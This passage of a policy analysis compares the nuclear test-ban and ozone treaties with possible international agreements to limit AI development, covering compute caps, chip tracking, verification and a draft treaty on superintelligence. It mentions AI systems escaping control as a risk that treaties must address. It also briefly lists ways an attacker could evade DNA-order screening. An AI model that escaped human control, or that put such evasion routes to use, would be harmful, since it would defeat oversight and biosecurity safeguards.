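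A ban on nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect them from a distance. In July 1963 the three governments settled for that ban, and signed the treaty three weeks after talks opened in Moscow. Sir Michael Wright, a British delegate to the earlier talks, thought the shock of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 finally pushed them to agree. By then the nuclear powers had learned to test underground, so they could accept the ban and keep developing warheads.

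In the preamble to the *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), the three original governments said they were "determined to continue negotiations" towards ending all tests. They set no deadline and created no body to prepare the next step. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all three of these governments, so any one of them can stop the treaty from becoming a complete ban.

### Testing after 1963

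Governments tested nuclear weapons more often after the treaty than before it. The figures below are sums of the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Period | Nuclear tests, all countries | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1962 | 550 | 31 |
| 1963 | 50 | 50 |
| 1964–1992 | About 1,430 | 49 |
| 1993–2017 | 23 | 1 |

The treaty was signed in 1963, a year after testing peaked at 178 tests. But the United States began a new series of underground tests in Nevada within a week of signing. In the IAEA essays, Frank Barnaby, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts about 380 underground tests by the two superpowers over the next ten years. China and France did not join and carried out 43 tests in the atmosphere during the same decade.

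In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They could still develop most kinds of warhead under that limit. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how the treaty stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

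In 1988, other governments proposed amending the 1963 treaty to extend its ban to all environments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. The United States strongly opposed any such amendment, and the treaty's rules allowed it to block one on its own.

Negotiators finally began work on a complete ban in January 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and both Moscow and Washington had stopped testing. A deadline in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty helped them. Most countries had promised under that treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons, but its initial term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent, and at the same conference they set 1996 as the target for finishing a test ban. *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians against nuclear war, notes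 that the talks made serious progress only after that extension.

India then blocked the text in Geneva, where the negotiating forum worked by consensus. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty got around a consensus rule in the same way 17 years later.

However, the drafters had put another veto in the text by requiring 44 named states to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications by September 2026, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected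 the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents believed that others would cheat undetected.

A global network of sensors already looks for nuclear tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. The United States has accused China of a very small test in June 2020. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, explains that the seismic data are inconclusive and that nobody can demand an inspection to settle the question. Verification had much the same gap in 1963. When President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, he cited other countries' tests, although the United States had not resumed its own by September 2026. Russia and China deny testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

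### Did the partial ban help or hinder a complete one?

Critics of the 1963 treaty argue that it removed the fallout that had made voters care about testing. Wright recalled that the public sent tens of thousands of letters during the negotiations, including one complaining that elk had become too radioactive to eat. By 1970, the annual fallout of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was 5 per cent of the 1963 figure. Wright saw the treaty as a step in arms control, but he conceded that some people had come to regard it as a "clean air bill", and he thought the drive for controls had slackened.

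The later history of the inspection dispute supports the critics. Barnaby writes that by 1973 seismologists had become so much better at identifying explosions that verification was no longer a serious barrier. Yet the superpowers had held no substantial talks on underground tests for ten years, and their positions had not changed. If inspection had been the real obstacle, better instruments should have led them to resume serious talks. It is harder to show that continued fallout would have done so. Both governments wanted new warheads, and they might have moved their tests underground without a treaty once the public complained enough.

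Defenders of the partial test ban point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which followed five years later. Barnaby doubts that governments would have negotiated it without the ban. Delcoigne traces the later treaty's duty not to help others acquire the bomb to a weaker promise in the 1963 treaty not to encourage or take part in anyone's prohibited tests. Testing underground also cost more. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks this slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even though the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race. President Kennedy had feared 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but only six countries had tested a device by then.

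Other causes also contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Wright observed that states without nuclear weapons worried most about their neighbours acquiring them. These states would have wanted a non-proliferation treaty anyway. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Hatz also notes that historians have only one nuclear age to study, so they cannot test what would have happened without a particular step.

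The partial ban probably made the Non-Proliferation Treaty somewhat easier to reach, but its promise of a complete ban had very little effect. Although North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear device this century, other countries' restraint owes more to the end of the Cold War and the bargaining over the Non-Proliferation Treaty's extension in 1995 than to the promise in the partial ban's 1963 preamble.

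### How the ozone treaties tightened

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments spent years disagreeing about the remedy. The United States and several others wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a ceiling on production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home.

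The Vienna Convention of March 1985 avoided the dispute by requiring no cuts. Its members promised to cooperate on research and exchange information. But the conference passed a resolution asking the UN's environment programme to organise talks on a protocol, with 1987 as the target. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

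Negotiators met the target with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. The last cut would happen unless two-thirds of members, representing two-thirds of their total consumption, voted to stop it. Developing countries had ten more years. The protocol took effect in January 1989, once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. That condition named no specific countries, so none could hold up the protocol as nine states have held up the test ban.

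In London in 1990, members replaced the 50 per cent cut with an agreement to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries ended their production by 2010. Later decisions also covered many CFC substitutes, including some that warm the climate but do not harm ozone. Every UN member state has ratified both treaties, and Finke finds that none has withdrawn from either.

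Much of this speed came from a procedure called adjustment, which lets members tighten the limits on a chemical already on the protocol's list without a new treaty. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. The original rule also required the majority to represent at least half of members' consumption, which protected the large users. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced that requirement with one for majorities of both developed and developing countries. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it.

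Scientists gave members a reason to use this power. The protocol requires a review at least every four years, beginning in 1990. Before each review, panels of experts report on the state of the ozone layer and on which chemicals industry can do without. The technology panels include engineers from companies that use the chemicals, who know which substitutes work.

Trade limits and money brought in the rest of the world. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and later to stop exporting to them, so a manufacturer could not avoid the limits by moving to one of those countries. China and India, which expected to need many more refrigerators, stayed out at first. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

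The ozone case meets the causal part of the test better than any of the weapons treaties do. The 1985 conference scheduled the talks that produced the protocol, and members used the protocol's own panels and procedure to agree on the phase-out. But outside developments also helped. In 1988 a large scientific review attributed the loss of ozone to CFCs, and DuPont, the biggest producer, announced that it would stop making them. DuPont had said two years earlier that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. The first cuts therefore helped create the substitutes that made a phase-out affordable.

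### What AI has in common with CFCs

Like CFCs, frontier models come from a few companies, and the chips they need come from even fewer, so a government that wanted to track production would know which companies to monitor. Governments could conceivably also limit trade, using the same control of markets and chip supplies that a breakaway AI treaty would need.

The damage is harder to measure. Abuse images have identifiable victims, but nobody can measure from year to year how close anyone is to losing control of an AI system. Counting accidents is a partial substitute. The AI Risk Repository, a database that Finke cites, recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Finke warns that a period with few incidents while restrictions are in force would not show that lifting them was safe, and that someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause incidents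 on purpose.

There is also no good substitute for the AI capabilities that a harder limit would take away. An image generator with strong safeguards can replace one without them, much as a new refrigerant replaced an old one, but a company or army that wants the extra capability of a stronger general model cannot get it from a weaker one. The closest thing to a substitute would be a reliable way to control very capable models, which would let developers comply without falling behind.

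Rivalry makes this worse for AI. No government feared that another would gain a military advantage from CFCs, and the United States stood to gain from cutting its own use whatever others did, because less ultraviolet light would mean fewer skin cancers. Ozone loss was also slow, and Finke contrasts its roughly steady pace with AI's exponential development. He concludes that states cannot copy the Vienna Convention by agreeing on research now and restrictions later. An AI agreement would need some restrictions from the start.

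### Dates, triggers and exits

A review date obliges governments to meet and explain themselves, but not to act. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have held regular review conferences since 1980 and still have no inspectors. Reviews work better when members receive an expert report beforehand and can make decisions at the meeting that are binding without ratification. Four years between reviews would be too long for AI, and annual reviews seem more reasonable.

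Automatic tightening puts the burden on the governments that oppose the next step. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments that disliked the 50 per cent cut had to win a vote against it. The 1963 treaty included no such step, so governments that wanted a complete ban had to persuade everyone who disliked it. States accept an automatic step more readily when it is some years away, but a step set that far ahead may come too late for a technology whose dangers could arrive sooner.

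Drafters can deal with that by tying the step to a measured capability instead of a date, or to whichever comes first. Developers have begun to discuss such triggers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training and falls as models improve. A laboratory would cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In response, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the American developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with the same loss could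 differ greatly in what they can do.

Other measures have problems too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If that continues, a trigger based on a particular test could stop working just as it became important, so the body that runs the test needs the power to replace it.

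The same body needs to see the evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Such redactions may be reasonable when a company lets evaluators in voluntarily. But if a treaty allowed them, governments deciding whether a rival had crossed a limit would have to trust a verdict without seeing the evidence for it.

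A trigger's wording also has to work against people who try to get around it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define the work that a limit on AI development should cover. They want a definition that still slows progress even if companies relabel their projects, and on which reasonable experts would mostly agree. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let important work escape. The 1963 treaty was worded less carefully. It prohibits underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, but does not say how much debris counts. When leaks from American and Soviet tests crossed borders, the affected governments treated them as merely "technical" violations.

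Drafters also have to decide how an agreement ends. Finke surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found none that specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and lapses. They mostly set rules for members that want to leave early. Some have a fixed term, such as START, which had a 15-year term with possible five-year extensions. Its successor, New START, ran for ten years and then for five more. Russia suspended its participation before the end, and the treaty has now expired. A time limit can force a useful decision, as in 1995, but it can also leave no agreement in force.

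Finke applies this record to a cap on frontier training and proposes the following sequence:

1. The restrictions apply from the start and last five years.
2. During that time a new organisation works out *relaxation conditions*, meaning what must be true before states can safely raise the cap. The conditions must address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
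3. The parties decide whether to accept the conditions. If they cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
4. Any party may leave at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

Finke judges possible conditions mainly by how accurately they track the danger, then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily others can verify them, and whether earlier treaties used anything similar. A fixed date is easy to verify but inaccurate, because the danger may be just as great when the date arrives. Developers can also spend the last year preparing to race. A condition based on real progress in safety would be accurate, but experts do not agree on what would count, so he would let a new body settle the conditions later.

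The third step is the weak point, because a state that wants to resume unrestricted training only has to reject the conditions and refuse an extension. Finke mentions a variation in which the consent of only some parties would be enough. Drafters could go further and keep the restrictions in place until a qualified majority votes to relax them, although fewer states would then sign.

Finke bases the four months for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. He would leave the withdrawal clause out if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined. Barnaby criticised the 1963 treaty for letting parties leave at three months' notice whenever they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. He wanted a future ban to list the events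 that would count. A list would help other countries judge whether a withdrawal was justified, but it could not stop a determined government from leaving. North Korea gave reasons when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

### A sample clause

Suppose that states have agreed to prohibit AI help with biological and chemical weapons, and that the next step would stop developers from publishing the weights of models that are dangerously good at giving such help. A clause committing members to this harder limit might read:

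1. Within twelve months of entry into force, the Parties shall appoint a Technical Panel. The Panel shall devise confidential tests of how much a model helps an untrained person to make a biological or chemical weapon, and shall revise them every year.
2. Each Party shall ensure that developers in its territory give the Panel the access it needs to run the tests.
3. From 1 January 2030, each Party shall prohibit the publication of the weights of any model that scores above the level in Annex A. If the Panel finds that a model has passed that level earlier, the prohibition applies 90 days after the finding.
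4. Paragraph 3 applies unless two-thirds of the Parties, including a majority of those listed in Annex B, decide otherwise after receiving a report from the Panel.
5. The Parties may change the level in Annex A by the same majority. The change binds all Parties after six months.
6. A Party may withdraw at twelve months' notice, and shall state its reasons.

Annex B would list the countries that host frontier developers, and would serve the same purpose as consumption did in the Montreal Protocol's voting rule. If it contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so neither could cancel the prohibition alone. The notice period is longer than Finke's because this clause limits publication rather than training. A member would not need to leave quickly to keep up with a rival, but once it had left, a developer there could publish a dangerous model in a day and nobody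 could recall the copies.

A government that disliked the clause would probably not attack its purpose. It would propose small changes to the wording:

| Original | Likely proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "shall prohibit" from 2030 | "shall consider measures to prohibit" | A promise to keep talking, as in 1963 |
| Applies unless the Parties vote otherwise | Applies once the Parties so decide by consensus | Any one state can prevent the step |
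| The Panel tests models | Each Party tests its own developers' models | Rivals have to take the result on trust |
| Changes to the level bind everyone | A Party may object and keep the old level | Members have different limits |
| All developers in a Party's territory | Except for work related to national security | Government laboratories and their contractors escape |
| No special condition for entry into force | Every state in Annex B must ratify first | One absent state suspends everything, as with the test ban |

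Some of these concessions would weaken the agreement much less than others. If a state may object to a stricter level, the rest can still adopt it, and they can discourage objections by refusing to admit models from countries that use the exception. Letting national laboratories run the first round of tests may also be tolerable if the Panel can repeat them. The consensus proposal is the one to resist longest, because it would leave the date in the third paragraph with no effect.

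## Moving from banned uses to limits on AI development

Governments that have banned AI help with biological and chemical weapons will already have people who can test what a model knows. To cap the training of frontier models, they would also need to know where the world's AI chips are and what each large group of chips is doing. They would learn very little about either from enforcing a use ban, because enforcers look at a model's outputs and who requested them.

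### How to check a use ban

Hotlines and technology companies find known abuse images by matching hashes, which are short strings of numbers that software computes from images. Once an analyst confirms that an image is illegal, its hash goes on a shared list, and platforms compare the hash of each upload with that list. Some kinds of hash stay nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the picture. But a newly generated image isn't on the list, so matching does little against AI-made material until someone has found and reported it. Developers can also use the lists to remove known abuse images from their data before training.

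Classifiers fill part of the gap. These programs judge whether a request or output belongs to a prohibited category, even if nobody has seen it before. Their mistakes matter a great deal when very few requests are prohibited. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are for prohibited material. If its classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 lawful requests, it flags 950 real violations and about 100,000 innocent requests each day. The company could block everything the classifier flags, but it could not sensibly report all of it to the police. A treaty that required reports would have to fund human reviewers or a second, more careful check.

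Before a release, the developer and outside testers try to make the model misbehave. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) says such tests can prove little. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the results considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. The paper also cites Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer hard questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a weapon.

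Companies that make DNA to order can still stop an attacker whom an AI model has already helped. They check who the customer is and compare the order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins. To avoid these checks, an attacker might look for a supplier that does not do them, split the order among several suppliers, or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. AI design tools can also change a toxin's sequence while keeping its effect, and the new version may not resemble any of the known sequences.

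The remaining work falls to the police, who buy illegal tools undercover, follow payments, seize computers and ask foreign forces for evidence.

### How to check a limit on development

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan on machines from ASML. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips before anyone buys them.

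Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's governance team, think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million Nvidia H100 chips into China. Scher's team would start with compulsory declarations and compare them with manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. The power lines for a site that size are visible even in commercial satellite images. Inspectors might also have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a hidden data centre.

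Small groups of chips are harder to see but also take longer to train anything large. Scher and colleagues base their deadlines on this.

| Size of cluster, in H100s or their equivalent | Time to perform 10^24 operations at full speed | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

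Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to report this, but engineers have yet to develop them. Until then inspectors would need continuous physical access, which governments and companies are likely to resist because they run confidential work on the same machines.

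Improving a training method may take few chips, so evidence of prohibited research has to come mainly from people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills, so officials could interview many of them. A secret project would also employ builders, electricians and cooling engineers, any of whom might report it. The draft agreement would protect whistleblowers and give them a confidential way to report. That protection would work better in some countries than in others, since a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a state project would take a much greater risk than an American who reported a private company.

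### What a use ban leaves in place

The next table compares what a use ban creates with what a limit on development needs.

| Part of the system | Under a use ban | What a limit on development needs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing bodies | Staff who measure what a model will help people do | Staff who measure general ability and signs of losing control | Mostly, if the ban covers weapons, and very little if it covers only images |
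| Incident reports | Reports of misuse | Reports of escapes, hidden training and failed safeguards | The channel and secrecy rules do, but the categories have to grow |
| Shared definitions | "Developer", "model", "release" | Also "training run", "AI chip" and a way to count operations | Partly |
| Contacts | Police, child-protection officials, health ministries | Export-control, intelligence and defence officials | Partly, and least for a crime treaty |
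| Image matching and classifiers | Essential | Not needed | No |
| Customer checks | DNA suppliers | Sellers of chips and computing time | The method does, but the staff and the lists do not |
| Chip register and inspections | None | Essential | Governments have to build them from nothing |
| Limits on research | None | Needed to keep a compute cap effective | Governments have to build them from nothing |
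| Whistleblower protection | Usually for reports of crime | For reports of hidden chips and research | Only if drafters extend it |

A ban on uses lacks the parts of a development agreement that would have to work between rivals. A testing body could run for years under a weapons ban without knowing whether an undeclared data centre exists. Drafters can narrow this gap by adding a few duties to the first agreement that a use ban does not strictly require, such as reporting chip sales, notifying other parties of large training runs and protecting staff who report concealment.

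Some developers may accept outside evaluators before any treaty requires it. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They would report incidents and monitor how the company divides its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that all AI companies publish this division and have an auditor verify it. Companies would then have to keep research on new capabilities below a fixed share of their computing power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a limit of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They consider this too short and would use the year to put a lasting agreement in place.

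A government that had audited its own companies this way would know how to do much of what a cap requires, but it would still need a way to convince a rival that the audit covered every data centre in the country.

### Open-weight models

Most checks on users stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download such an *open-weight* model and alter it in private. Tests before publication, DNA suppliers' checks and police work still help because they don't depend on watching how people use the model.

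Limits on development leave a similar gap, because retraining an image model on pictures of one child takes a tiny fraction of the computing they would cover. The MIRI draft leaves training runs below 10^22 operations unsupervised, and 16 H100 chips can perform that many operations in about a week.

Further training can also make a published model more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* lists three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came largely from later training, so someone who starts from published weights can improve a model without repeating the first stage of training. Scher and colleagues would therefore set a separate limit for existing models, prohibiting any further training above 10^23 operations.

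Nobody can recall published weights, so more of them will be in circulation each year that passes without a rule. Scher and colleagues suggest that, as one immediate step, the United States work with China on standards for open weights and on tests of whether models help with biological and other weapons. Such standards would fit well in a first agreement because both governments have reason to fear terrorists who can download a model that helps with these weapons. Companies that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek, would bear more of the burden than those that do not.

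### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 as an example of what governments could sign if they decided to stop the race to superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect the two to attract nearly every other country through security guarantees and access to computing, with sanctions for those that hold out. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could commit to the terms without formally joining, as it already does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

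The draft uses compute thresholds both as triggers and as ceilings:

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must each approve the run.
- Above 10^24, training is prohibited, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

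Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 for 16 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A technical body would publish a list of approved training methods, and supervised training runs could use only those.

The limits on research would be the most unusual part. Members would have to control or prohibit work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. MIRI cites as a precedent the American *Atomic Energy Act* of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. But thousands of private researchers already publish work on AI algorithms, whereas only governments could build nuclear weapons.

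If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or airstrikes on its facilities. The draft would require them to stop once the threat had ended. The drafters argue that states would consider such attacks with or without a treaty, and that written rules would restrain those states. A government that doubted its rival's motives might read the clause as permission to bomb its data centres.

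AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes a different direct route. Under its "Plan A", governments would delay superintelligence until 2040, but would publish all AI research rather than restrict it, and would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Both plans depend on knowing where the chips are.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a hard limit, and they sketch a hypothetical scenario, which they do not recommend, in which governments reach it in stages. In the first stage, the United States and China jointly declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes and will not be the first to attack each other's critical infrastructure with it. They also start tracking chips. In the second, they exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They then negotiate the limit and test methods for checking compliance before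 the full agreement takes effect.

The best-known direct proposal has a staged version that begins with prohibited uses. But its first prohibition covers cyberattacks, which the two governments may well want to carry out, so they would give up more by accepting it than by accepting a ban on abuse images. The governments also begin counting chips when they make the declaration, without first seeing whether it works.

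### Whether to go straight to the hard limit

Scher and colleagues give three main reasons for stopping early. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a government that waits for clear signs of danger may act too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive checks. Waiting also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres.

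A use ban does not answer any of these, because it does not slow the training of new models.

MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement "does not exist today", but argues that people could once have said the same of many policies that governments later adopted quickly. It adds that an alarming near miss or a surge of public concern could change the political situation. A finished text would then save time, but governments would still need trained inspectors, and those that had never exchanged data about chips would have to start during a crisis.

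An incrementalist can argue that refusing to ban AI help with weapons does not bring limits on AI development closer if neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to negotiate them. The ban could give both governments experience testing models together, and it would do some good even if nothing followed. If a crisis then made leaders willing to go further, they would already have an international body to expand. Scholefield and colleagues propose something in between, a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development if the risk was unacceptable. Governments could adopt some parts at once and add others as research improves.

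Domestic limits are another possible first step. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States might slow its own companies first and expand the rules internationally later. They expect this to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is not long, but a government with working domestic controls would have something specific to offer in negotiations.

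The incrementalist's answer is persuasive if the first agreement begins to build the missing parts, but weak if the agreement covers only abuse images. Even then, the time spent on the agreement matters only if governments treat it as a reason to postpone the other talks.

### How quickly a compute cap loosens

A cap on training compute limits what developers can build only as long as they need that much compute to build it. Better methods let them reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining results from 38 tests, and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

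*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

In this equation *k* measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with their old compute divided by e^(Δ*b*/*k*). Ho and colleagues estimate Δ*b* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, so the compute required falls about sixfold each year. A cap that starts at 10^26 therefore has to fall to 10^26/6^*t* after *t* years to hold capability steady.

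| Annual gain in efficiency | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3 times (older estimate, used in the MIRI draft) | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |
| 50 times (highest estimate) | 2×10^24 | 4×10^22 |

The range is wide because *k* comes from only three model families, all from Meta, and one gives a much higher rate than the other two. Drafters should therefore use sixfold for planning and expect to revise it.

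Governments could also keep the cap fixed and accept that models will improve beneath it. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were frozen. The most capable models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On those figures, a fixed cap would prevent less than half of this progress, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well.

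The decline might be slower under a strict cap. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a new method saves about 10 per cent at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If a treaty kept every run small, developers would gain less from such methods. But progress could also speed up as AI systems do more of the research, and Ho and colleagues' figures cover models only up to late 2025.

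Information from Anthropic suggests that a ceiling of 10^26 operations is already too high. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that set performance records, as Radar Digital reports. A ceiling of 10^26 at the start of 2026 would not have stopped any of those models. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that rules which apply only above 10^26 may not cover capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported a Californian law on AI safety, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

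The disclosure also makes hidden projects look easier. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Plan A would publish new training methods on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously, and backslashN fears that smaller, unwatched clusters may soon be large enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not all. Nesov guesses that the strongest ones used more than 10^26, so the most dangerous capabilities may still need a lot of compute.

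Both could be right at different times. At full speed, 1,000 H100s would take more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, which is too slow for a secret project that needs results quickly. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a month. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, such a cluster costs around $30 million, which many governments and companies could afford. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either begin with a large share of the world's chips or keep adding smaller clusters to their list.

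### Comparing AI with the pace of treaties

Even the fastest steps in treaty history took so long that a compute cap would have lost most of its effect in the meantime. The table applies the two middle rates to a cap of 10^26 set at the start of each interval.

| Step | Time taken | Cap needed at the end, 3 times a year | Cap needed at the end, 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the weaker mine protocol to the signing of the Ottawa Convention (1996–97) | 19 months | 1.8×10^25 | 5.9×10^24 |
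| From the Salisbury attack to the listing of Novichok (2018–20) | 27 months | 8.4×10^24 | 1.8×10^24 |
| From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol (1985–87) | 30 months | 6.4×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 |
| From the ban on biological weapons to the ban on chemical weapons (1972–93) | 21 years | Too long to extrapolate | Too long to extrapolate |
| From the partial to the comprehensive nuclear test ban (1963–96) | 33 years | Too long to extrapolate | Too long to extrapolate |

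The number of operations at which negotiators would have to set the cap falls almost a hundredfold, at the central rate, over an interval as long as the one between the two ozone treaties. A cap that seemed moderate when the talks began would by then have to be nearly as strict as the one in the MIRI draft. The intervals were longer for the weapons treaties that most resemble a cap on frontier AI. In those treaties, too, rival powers had to give something up and check on each other.

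These comparisons are evidence against slow negotiation of any kind. Negotiations that go straight to limits on AI development have no start date, so nobody can say that they would be faster. A sequence of agreements takes less time if governments prepare the second agreement while they negotiate the first, as they did with the ozone treaties.

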